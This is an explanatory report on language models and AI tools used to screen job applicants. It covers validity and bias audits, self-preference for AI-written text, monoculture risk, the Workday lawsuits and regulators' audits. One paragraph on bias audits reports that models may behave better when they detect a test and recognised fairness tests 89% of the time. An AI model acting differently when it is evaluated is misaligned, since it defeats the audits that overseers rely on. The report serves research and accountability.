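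A fit score can end up measuring only how much applicants resemble people the firm has already hired. Suppose 80% of a firm's best performers listed a team sport when they applied, compared with 40% of current applicants. A model trained to distinguish the best performers from the applicants will give people who list a team sport six times the odds of being a good match as people who don't (the odds of listing one are 4 to 1 among the performers and 2 to 3 among the applicants). But if 80% of the firm's worst performers also listed a team sport, listing one doesn't help predict performance and only reflects whom the firm used to hire.

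The supplier can avoid this mistake by comparing good performers with poor ones, since the sport would then get no weight. But the model would still have the problem of selective labels and learn any favouritism in managers' ratings.

The US Office of Personnel Management describes a more cautious use of fit in *Job-Fit Measures*. It says research on using job-fit measures to screen people out is "still in its infancy", but employers can give them to applicants before any other test so that those who see a poor match can withdraw. An applicant who learns that the job involves constant travel may know better than any software whether that would be a problem. This approach works only if the employer describes the job honestly, and people who badly need work may apply anyway.

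### Why automation may give fit more weight

Employers that automate screening may rely more on fit. Recruiters told Surati and colleagues that they no longer trusted résumés and cover letters that AI might have written, and several had gone back to "gut instinct" or "vibe checks". Some also saw judging fit as the part of their job that software could not take over. One recruiter wondered whether an avatar might eventually conduct all the interviews. She was learning to ask more about "the human experience" because she believed that was what got people hired.

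Screening on skill also makes fit matter more in the final ranking. If a tool passes only the top tenth of applicants on skill, those who remain are much more alike in skill than the original pool (a standard deviation of 0.41 instead of 1) but vary almost as much in fit. If a manager then gives skill a weight of 0.6 and fit a weight of 0.4, differences in fit will affect the ranking more than differences in skill. Something similar happened in the firms Rivera studied, where interviewers gave fit more weight than grades or work experience after an initial screen based mostly on university prestige.

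How much this happens in practice is unknown. Surati and colleagues did not measure how recruiters weighed fit before and after they began using AI, and they acknowledge that people also relied on fit when hiring without software. Employers can also respond to unreliable applications without falling back on instinct, as those on Freelancer.com did when they turned to workers' reputation scores.

Some of the recruiters recognised the danger. One said that AI would not judge whether a candidate felt right for a manager, but also that her own bias was "so imbued in all of our hiring" and that she had mixed feelings about it. A chief executive said she had not wanted to hire an applicant because someone on her team already knew the person, but ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, and she made the hire after seeing very good results on a take-home assessment. She credited ChatGPT with being unbiased,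 though it was the assessment that showed the applicant could do the work.

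## Audits of language models that screen résumés

Researchers can audit a language model for bias without hiring anyone. They give it pairs of résumés that differ in one known respect, such as the applicant's name or a single skill, and count how often it chooses each version. If only the names differ, any consistent preference comes from the names. If one résumé has a required skill that the other lacks, the model should choose the one with the skill. Economists developed the method by sending matched applications to real employers. Researchers can run tens of thousands of pairs through a model, so an audit can detect differences too small to show up in one employer's records.

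### Choosing the better candidate

Most audits test only for bias. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also tested whether models can pick the better of two applicants. Recruiters' opinions are an unreliable standard, so the researchers created résumés for which the job description determines who is better qualified. They collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories, had language models list the required and preferred qualifications for each job, and generated a résumé with exactly the required ones. They made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones.

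The model under test sees two résumés in random order and can choose one or abstain. Castleman and colleagues calculate two scores:

criterion validity = unequal pairs in which the model picks the better candidate ÷ all unequal pairs

discriminant validity = equal pairs in which the model abstains ÷ all equal pairs

If a model picks the better candidate in 90 of 100 unequal pairs, abstains in nine and picks the weaker candidate in one, its criterion validity is 0.90. Tossing a coin would give 0.50. A model that always abstained would score 0 for criterion validity but a perfect 1 for discriminant validity, so an employer needs to know both scores.

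The table shows criterion validity by the number of qualifications that differed, averaged over résumés written by Claude and by Gemini.

| Model | One | Two | Three | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
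| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

When only one qualification differed, every model except Claude Sonnet 4 fell below 0.90. Castleman and colleagues suspect that such small differences are common among applicants for competitive jobs.

Most of the errors were abstentions, which take some of a recruiter's time but do not reject the better applicant. Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest overall score in the table, but it picked the weaker candidate in only about 2% of pairs. Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher but picked the weaker candidate in about 18%. The distinction between abstaining and picking the weaker candidate disappears if an employer's software has to rank everyone, as many systems do.

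Scores were lower in more realistic conditions. On anonymised résumés from Reddit, criterion validity fell by 0.09 on average. Models also did slightly worse when the missing qualification was a soft skill, such as curiosity, than when it was a degree.

In this audit, the "better" candidate is the one who meets more of the listed requirements. A model with a perfect score would therefore still enforce any requirements left over from old postings. The better candidate in each pair has every qualification the other has, plus at least one more. Real applicants more often have different strengths, as when one has more experience and the other has a relevant certificate, and the audit has no right answer for those cases.

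### Newer models and other ways of asking

The models in that audit date from 2025 or earlier. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) applied the same method in November 2026 to four models that anyone can download: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and asked the models for judgements in six forms, including a yes or no, a score out of 100 and a choice between two résumés. The 15 experts who checked the résumés agreed with the intended order 81% of the time on average, so even the "known" answers are open to some dispute.

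For all four models, scores reflected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did. When MiniMax-M3 scored résumés for a software engineering job, the average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications. When they asked it for a yes or no instead, it shortlisted every version every time.

The same score means different things for different models. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated a model's acceptances from its rejections ranged from 53 to 73, depending on the model. An employer that changed models but kept a pass mark of 60 could end up with a very different shortlist.

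In direct comparisons of two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one significantly more often when it came second. When it came first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time. When asked whether particular qualifications were present, all four models reliably identified added qualifications, but the share of missing ones they identified ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

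*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested newer commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for bias. The study did not measure how often these models choose the better candidate, so it is unclear whether the newest models share the weaknesses of GPT-4o mini.

### Race and gender

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for 6,006 real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer a telephone interview.

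GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, and gave both applicants the same answer in the rest. The difference of 510 pairs gave white-named applicants an advantage of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. A field experiment at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points, also in favor of white-named applicants.

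Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names over white names, two did so by margins that could be due to chance given the number of models tested, and four had no significant gap. The table gives examples, along with results from a similar test of gender.

| Model | Share of applicants accepted | Racial gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 91% | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
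| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 25% | Not significant | 5.80 for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 42% | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (2025) | 44% | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | 78% | Not significant | Not significant |

The racial bias reversed between GPT-3.5 Turbo and many later models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model representing the older generation. It also accepted 91% of applicants, which is unusual for a screening tool. Its racial gap looks proportionally larger when measured by rejections, since it rejected about 10% of Black-named applicants and 8% of white-named ones.

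Some older models favoured women for jobs. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested seven models from around the same time, including GPT-3.5, on 120 real résumés. Across all seven, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés, but most of the models offered women lower salaries.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the racial reversal comes from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and avoids offensive answers. Their audit could not test this because it did not compare the same model before and after that stage. Two other studies made that comparison. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that post-training made models far more sensitive to applicants' identity, which helped women and Black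 candidates and hurt disabled ones. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found much smaller average shifts towards Black and female applicants across ten models. The racial shift came almost entirely from two of the models, whereas eight shifted against older applicants.

Castleman and colleagues also found this bias in favour of Black and female candidates when they gave models pairs of résumés with equal qualifications. When the résumés openly revealed race and gender, for example through an award from a professional association, models wrongly preferred white men in 14% of cases and other candidates in 24% on average. GPT-5 showed hardly any difference between groups when it had to choose.

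The newest models may have less bias of either kind. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five of them the same 12 résumés under 40 different names, along with similar tests for loans and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after a correction for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, which is consistent with zero. On a five-point rating scale, Black names scored about 0.05 points higher, a difference that was also not significant after the correction. The order of the résumés had at least as large an effect as any name, and the first of four gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking.

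These results could be misleading if models behave better when they detect a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under different names, and the models always ranked them equal. When later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. However, the models also ranked the applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the identical text may be enough to explain the ties. The researchers therefore disguised the test by giving the four applicants different qualifications, and only 2% of the answers about the request's purpose then mentioned fairness or bias. None did for single applications, which makes it less likely that models gave Gao and colleagues artificially fair answers.

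An audit's own procedure can also make a bias appear. In a side experiment on the wording of instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran found what appeared to be a 0.32-point lower rating for applications with Black names. They noticed that their procedure had assigned Black names to weaker applications more often. When they compared the same applications, the gap almost disappeared.

A model can also show no bias on average and still give the same résumé very different scores under different names. Roy and colleagues compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes with other surnames and found no overall bias. But when they removed two qualifications from one résumé, GPT-OSS-120B lowered its score from 85 to 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and only to 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. For other pairs of names, the difference went the opposite way. The researchers picked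 these examples afterwards from many names, so they are not typical, but rejecting an applicant because of such a difference would still be unjustified.

### Same qualifications, different wording

Irrelevant details other than names can also change a decision. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and rewrote each résumé in four ways. One version added repetition, another turned bullet points into paragraphs, a third had the smooth style of AI writing, and the fourth imitated the jumbled text that software can produce when it reads a file. An automatic check threw out rewrites that changed the facts.

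Each model scored every résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of two candidates at a time. Rewriting changed which candidate scored higher in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs, but rewriting changed its result in 30% of comparisons.

Those figures overstate the harm somewhat. About a fifth of the comparisons were between candidates at the same level, where a change matters less. The count also includes changes from a tie to a narrow lead and changes that corrected an earlier mistake. All the models were small and fairly old, and larger ones may be more consistent. The results of simple keyword matching changed in only 4% to 5% of comparisons, but the rewrites had kept most of the keywords. Keyword matching also put the stronger candidate first less than half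 the time.

The wording of the employer's prompt can affect a model's decisions, as can the wording of the résumé. Gerszberg and colleagues found that asking a model to give reasons made it 15% to 40% less likely to hire, depending on the rest of the prompt and how the résumé indicated gender. An employer that added this request to make decisions easier to check could unintentionally make its tool much stricter.

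Models also tend to favour text that a model wrote. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widespread. They had several models write a new opening summary for each one, using the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. The researchers measured its bias as

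bias = chance of choosing its own summary − chance of choosing the human one

After adjusting for length, tone and other features of the writing, the study found that the larger models had a bias of 67% to 82% toward their own summaries over human-written ones. GPT-4o had the highest bias, 82%, which means that it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

Xu and colleagues asked 18 people to judge a sample of the pairs, without knowing who had written each summary, to check whether the AI summaries were simply better written. The models tended to choose their own summaries even where these people thought the human one was better.

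"Self-preference" only partly describes this effect. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more often than not, and models showed no consistent preference between their own work and that of other models. Applicants may therefore benefit from using almost any good model, not just the one the employer uses. Castleman and colleagues also found that Claude and Gemini were not necessarily more accurate on résumés they had written, though this measures accuracy rather than preference.

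Xu and colleagues estimated the effect on hiring by simulating shortlists in which five AI-written and five human-written versions of the same candidates competed for four interviews. The AI-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in business jobs such as sales and accounting. In real hiring, candidates also differ in experience and skills, so style would have less influence on the result. The models in the main test are now old and were given only the résumé summaries.

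Two remedies reduced the bias. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the bias from 82% to 61% in GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% in Llama 3.3 70B. Combining GPT-4o's vote with those of two much smaller models that had little bias cut GPT-4o's 82% to 30%. But the small models can outvote GPT-4o and may be worse at recognising a good candidate, so an employer should check that the vote still selects the right people.

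### Stereotypes formed from early hires

The audits so far treat each decision separately, but an agent that remembers earlier hires could also learn from them. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player fills 40 vacancies in an imaginary town, and each vacancy has one applicant from each of four invented groups: the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. After each choice, the player learns whether the new employee succeeded. The player isn't told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

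The jobs fall into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Wu and colleagues measured how unevenly a player distributed each group across these types:

stratification = 2 − H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of a group's hires that went to each type of job. The score is 0 if the hires are spread evenly across the types and 2 if they are all in one type. A group with eight of its ten hires in one type and one in each of two others would score about 1.08. The researchers averaged the scores over all four groups and 30 games.

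Choosing at random scored 0.25, because a small number of random choices rarely splits perfectly evenly. People scored 0.84, and the leading models of the time averaged 1.39. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Newer and larger models generally scored higher than their predecessors. A group that got the doctors' jobs in one game might get the janitors' jobs in the next, so the models were not simply repeating a stereotype from their training data.

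The chance of success was 90% in every job, so any way of choosing would produce about 36 good hires out of 40. The models therefore did no worse at their task by repeating what had worked, but doing so harmed the groups. This is an extreme form of the problem that Li and colleagues' exploration bonus addresses, because a player who always sends Tufa applicants to the same jobs never learns how they would do in others.

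More information about applicants helped. In a similar game about resettling refugees, adding age and education reduced the average score by 0.70, and adding hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42. Asking the models to be fair had less effect than giving them a concrete reason to vary their choices. When offered a bonus of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of people from the same group already hired for that type of job, almost every model except Gemini spread the groups more evenly than random choice would.

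Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such a bonus could lower the quality of hires if groups really differ in relevant experience. Real résumés also contain much more than a group name and a few other details. The risk mainly applies to agents that carry feedback from one decision to the next, not to tools that judge each résumé afresh.

### When many employers use the same model

An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer loses one opportunity, but can be kept out of work if every employer makes the same mistake. Suppose someone applies to ten employers, each of which rejects 90% of applicants. If the decisions are independent, the chance of ten rejections is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If all ten use the same tool with the same criteria and make identical decisions, the chance is 90%.

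If ten employers each accept 10% of applicants, the average applicant gets one acceptance whether the employers decide independently or identically. When they decide independently, about 39% of applicants get exactly one acceptance and 26% get two or more. When they decide identically, 10% get all ten and everyone else gets none. Identical decisions also hurt the employers, because they all pursue the same few people.

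Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that employers as a group can do worse by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces. Identical decisions are not necessarily wrong, however, since ten careful recruiters might also agree on who is best.

Suppose two employers, picking in random order, each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. A shared tool ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, and each employer's own recruiter does so 50% of the time. In both cases, when the good applicant isn't first, they are equally likely to be second or third. If both employers use the tool, one of them hires the good applicant 80% of the time, because the second employer takes the next name on the same list. If both rely on their own recruiters, the figure is 81%, because the second recruiter may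 notice the good applicant when the first one didn't.

Each employer still has a reason to use the tool. Switching from a recruiter to the tool raises an employer's chance of hiring the good applicant from about 41% to 48% if the other employer relies on a recruiter, and from 38% to 40% if the other already uses the tool. Both therefore adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had.

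The loss in this example is tiny, and a slightly more accurate tool would turn it into a gain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model of the job market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. However, the same people can be rejected repeatedly even if overall welfare barely falls.

Even when employers use different screening products, some applicants risk rejection by all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that this risk arises because different models often make the same mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) did not study language models specifically, but found that machine-learning systems built from shared components can produce the same outcomes for the same people.

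Bone and colleagues tested how post-training affects this risk. They used ten models from ten developers, each before and after post-training. Every model compared the same pairs of invented profiles for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers varied the name and graduation date of one applicant in each pair to suggest race, gender and age, and repeated each comparison 20 times. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more than half the time.

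The models excluded 5.6% of applicants before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. The figure would be about 1% if ten models had chosen independently at random, and close to 50% if they had all made identical choices.

Most of the increase probably came from the models getting better at matching people to jobs. As models improve at this, they will agree more about which candidate is weaker. Skills, job titles and degrees explained 9.3% of the variation in the models' choices before post-training and 16.5% afterwards, while race, gender and age explained about 1.5% both times.

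After post-training, older applicants were still excluded more often than younger ones with the same qualifications (20.1% versus 14.5%). This bias matters more than a similar one at a single company because older applicants cannot avoid it by applying elsewhere. A paired audit that varied only race and gender would not have detected it.

The 17.3% figure is not an estimate of how many people will be shut out of work. All ten models judged the same applicant against the same rival for the same vacancy, whereas a real jobseeker applies for different jobs against different competitors. The models also had identical instructions, although employers write their own. All were small enough to run on one graphics processor, and saw short lists of facts instead of full résumés.

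### From an audit to a real hiring process

A small bias in scores can matter more when an employer sets a high pass mark. Suppose a tool scores one group 0.05 standard deviations lower on average, about the size of the largest name effect that Vohra and Ravikiran found in rankings. If half of the other group passes, 48% of this group does. If only the top 1% of the other group passes, people in this group are about 12% less likely to pass. Employers have to work out this effect themselves when an audit reports only average scores.

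Employers also add their own instructions, combine the model with fixed rules, and may remove names before the model sees an application. Each step can reduce a bias or introduce another. Recruiters who review the results might not correct them, since people mostly followed biased recommendations in the laboratory experiments by Wilson and colleagues. Evidence on complete systems in use comes mainly from lawsuits and regulators' audits.

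An employer could run a paired audit on its own process. Castleman and colleagues designed their method to work with any set of job descriptions, including a company's internal ones. The employer would need to use its actual prompt and pass mark, present each pair of résumés in both orders, and vary age and wording as well as names. It could also mix some of the pairs into the applications that recruiters review, to see whether the recruiters catch the tool's errors. The audit would show only whether the process follows the job description, because invented applicants have no job performance to measure.

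## Case records: lawsuits, regulators' audits and legal duties

Lawsuits and audits deal with complete hiring processes, including the employer's settings and the people who act on the scores. One of the best-known cases is a résumé tool that Amazon abandoned. Reuters reported in 2018 that engineers had trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers corrected for those terms but could not be sure that the tool would not disadvantage women in other ways. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, so the case shows that software can learn a bias from past hiring, but not that anyone lost a job because of it.

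The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, sued iTutorGroup, which hired online English tutors. The EEOC alleged that in 2020 the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, more than 200 applicants in total. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. The age rule came to light because a rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview.

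Few applicants would think of trying that, and nobody knows how many similar rules have gone unnoticed. Case records can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened, but they don't reliably show how often it happens, because many wronged applicants never find out and some who sue are mistaken about why they were rejected.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case is against Workday, a Californian company whose software employers use to collect and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, filed the proposed class action in February 2023. Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017, met the requirements, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. He alleges that Workday's tools learn from biased data and that some employers' personality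 tests screen out people with depression.

A hundred rejections can be weaker evidence than they seem. At the Fortune 500 company that Li and colleagues studied, about 5% of applicants got an interview and about 0.5% got a job. At those rates, someone who applied to 100 such companies would have a 61% chance of getting no job, but only a 0.6% chance of getting no interview. Mobley's claim that he never got past the first screening is therefore more striking than his failure to get a job. Even so, the rejections are not independent, because something in a résumé that puts off one employer may put off the rest, and it may have nothing to do with race, age or disability. The email at 1:50 a.m. suggests an automatic decision, but a fixed rule chosen by the employer could have produced it as easily as a trained model.

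The first legal obstacle was that Workday was not the employer. Federal discrimination law covers employers, their agents and employment agencies. In January 2024 the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint because it did not show that Workday was an employment agency, according to the law firm Proskauer. Mobley filed a new complaint that also called Workday an agent of its customers, and the EEOC supported him.

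In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the agent theory. She reasoned that rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are traditional functions of an employer, and that a company that takes over such a function can be liable for how it performs it, whether a person or a program does the work. By contrast, if an employer used a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, Lin wrote, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's software allegedly does more than apply the employer's criteria by rote, and the company's website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

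Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a supplier sells a tool knowing that it screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, but its customers don't know. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without the agent theory, it seemed nobody would be liable. Under the theory, the supplier may be liable too, and the employer is not excused, though Mobley sued only Workday.

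The order let Mobley pursue claims of disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. He must show a significant disparity, identify a practice and prove that the practice caused the disparity. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it.

### When a label counts as a decision

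In May 2025 Lin allowed people aged 40 or over to opt in to the age claim as a "collective". Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard at that stage a low bar. Workday argued that the collective had no members because its software does not recommend candidates. The software's Candidate Skills Match feature compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday maintained that the employer still had to act before anyone was rejected.

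Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) rejected this argument. Taking part in a decision covers more than automatic rejection, so an applicant labelled "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. Employers may have given the labels different weights, but whether the labels disadvantaged older applicants was a question common to all of them. The order left open which labels count as a denial, for example whether "good" does. Later in 2025, the court added two features of HiredScore, another Workday product, to the case, HR Dive reported.

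In March 2026 Lin confirmed that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims about age. She also dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff who had survived cancer and has asthma. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the plaintiffs had not described in their complaint how screening software could detect either condition. They rewrote it to allege that software can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns typical of treatment and recovery.

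On June 22, 2026, Lin let the revised claim proceed. This matters beyond Workday because many employers have screened applicants for gaps in employment. She also allowed people who live outside California to bring claims under the state's discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin threw out a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants and another about Workday's own hiring, but only because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

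### Workday's defence and what remains unproved

Workday calls the claims false. After the June ruling, it told HR Dive that its customers keep "full control of their hiring processes" and that its tools look only at qualifications. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) reported that in September the plaintiffs asked for class status, which would cover everyone who fits the class description unless they opt out. By then, more than 15,000 people had joined, or were about to join, the age collective.

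Workday opposed class status on November 10, 2026 and asked Lin to break up the collective, so that each person would have to sue alone. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that the case involves three different features built by two companies, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of people in the collective. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

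Workday could also use the plaintiffs' own statements to argue that older applicants did equally badly whether or not an employer had turned on one of the features. The plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had and nearly 500 that had not. But most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence, so these results are weak evidence for that argument. A better test would compare the interview rates of older and younger applicants at employers with the features and at employers without them. That requires applicants' ages or a proxy for them, and Lin has pointed to an earlier case against Google that used graduation dates.

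No court has found that Workday's software disadvantaged any group or caused a single rejection. The rulings so far determine only which claims the plaintiffs may try to prove. Lin will hear both November motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, the agent theory will still be available, but few people could afford to sue on their own.

The "full control" defence also requires evidence of what customers did. The ability to turn off a feature gives them only formal authority, and some of Workday's more than 11,500 customers may have read the applications labelled "low" while others did not.

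### Suing an employer, or asking to see the score

Few applicants have sued over screening tools. Experts have suggested that this is because many applicants don't know that an employer used AI and because such cases are complex, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

In August 2025 Arshon Harper sued an employer, the broadcaster Sirius XM, in Michigan, alleging that its screening software put Black applicants at a disadvantage by using details such as schools and postcodes. A suit against a single employer requires only that employer's records, which avoids Workday's objection that every customer uses the software differently. But a win would directly help only people who applied to that employer.

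In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed a lawsuit in California against Eightfold AI, whose software scores job applicants. They argue that the scores are consumer reports, the legal category that includes credit reports and background checks. If so, the 1970 Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law, gives applicants the right to see a report before an employer rejects them because of it, and to dispute mistakes. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that applicants share or customers provide.

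This argument does not require proof of bias, so the plaintiffs don't need the data on age and race that make Mobley's case difficult. It would also let applicants catch errors that reviewers miss, such as a score based on another person's work history. It would help less when a score is based on accurate facts but a badly chosen target variable.

### Regulators' and independent audits

Regulators can inspect a system without waiting for a complaint. The ICO audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools in the UK between August 2023 and May 2024 and made almost 300 recommendations, which the suppliers accepted in full or in part. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, and the ICO considered such guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias. Some suppliers collected far more personal information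 than they needed and kept it indefinitely, building large databases of potential candidates without the candidates' knowledge.

An employer that buys such a tool may not know any of this. The ICO's report names no suppliers, so it does not help the employer choose one. Zhao and Wei note that regulators' audits can reveal how systems fail in operation but may leave out details of the model. The ICO also audited too few suppliers to estimate how common each fault is.

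Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed a process from one end to the other. Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service, finds candidates for employers using a commercial platform called TalentClue. The audit covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022, and divides the process into seven stages:

1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
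2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The platform searches its database.
5. It returns the matching profiles.
6. The analyst picks a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews and chooses.

Software ran only two of these stages, but the agency could not check most of what happened at any of them. It did not know how TalentClue ranked people or whom the search had left out. The platform allowed analysts to filter by sex and age, and nobody recorded whether they did. Analysts kept no record of their keywords or their reasons for leaving someone off a shortlist, and employers did not systematically report what happened afterwards. The agency had no way to find and correct mistakes, so having people run most of the stages did not give it control.

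Overall, women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates for women and men show a different pattern.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Pay of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Pay above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
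| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

American regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 between two groups' selection rates as a sign of possible discrimination, though European law has no such threshold. The ratio of women's rate to men's fell below 0.80 for full-time jobs and for jobs with mid-range pay. Among people aged 46 to 55, 10.4% of women reached a shortlist, compared with 13.3% of men. An audit of only the total number of women hired would have missed these gaps.

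The gaps are real, but their cause is uncertain. The data don't cover candidates' skills or experience, so differences in qualifications may explain part of the gaps. Gender is also missing from 24% of the records. Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts. The data also include nobody aged 55 or over, though this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The service may have excluded these people, or someone may have removed their records from the data.

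Some of the groups are too small to support firm conclusions. The agency forwarded none of the non-binary candidates to an employer, but there were only 285 records for them. It forwarded about 0.5% of Spanish candidates, and at that rate there is about a 23% chance that nobody in a group of 285 would be forwarded. Only 3.5% of non-binary candidates reached a shortlist, compared with 11.9% of men, and chance is a less likely explanation for that gap.

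The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also shrank, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall rate fell from about 18% to 9% over that period, which would narrow the gap in points by itself. But if the two groups were about equal in size, women's rate rose from roughly 69% of men's to 87%, so the relative gap narrowed too. Galdón-Clavell concludes that employers need to monitor their systems continuously. That is reasonable given such changes, though Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas, an auditing firm that would benefit if they did.

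### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tools. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

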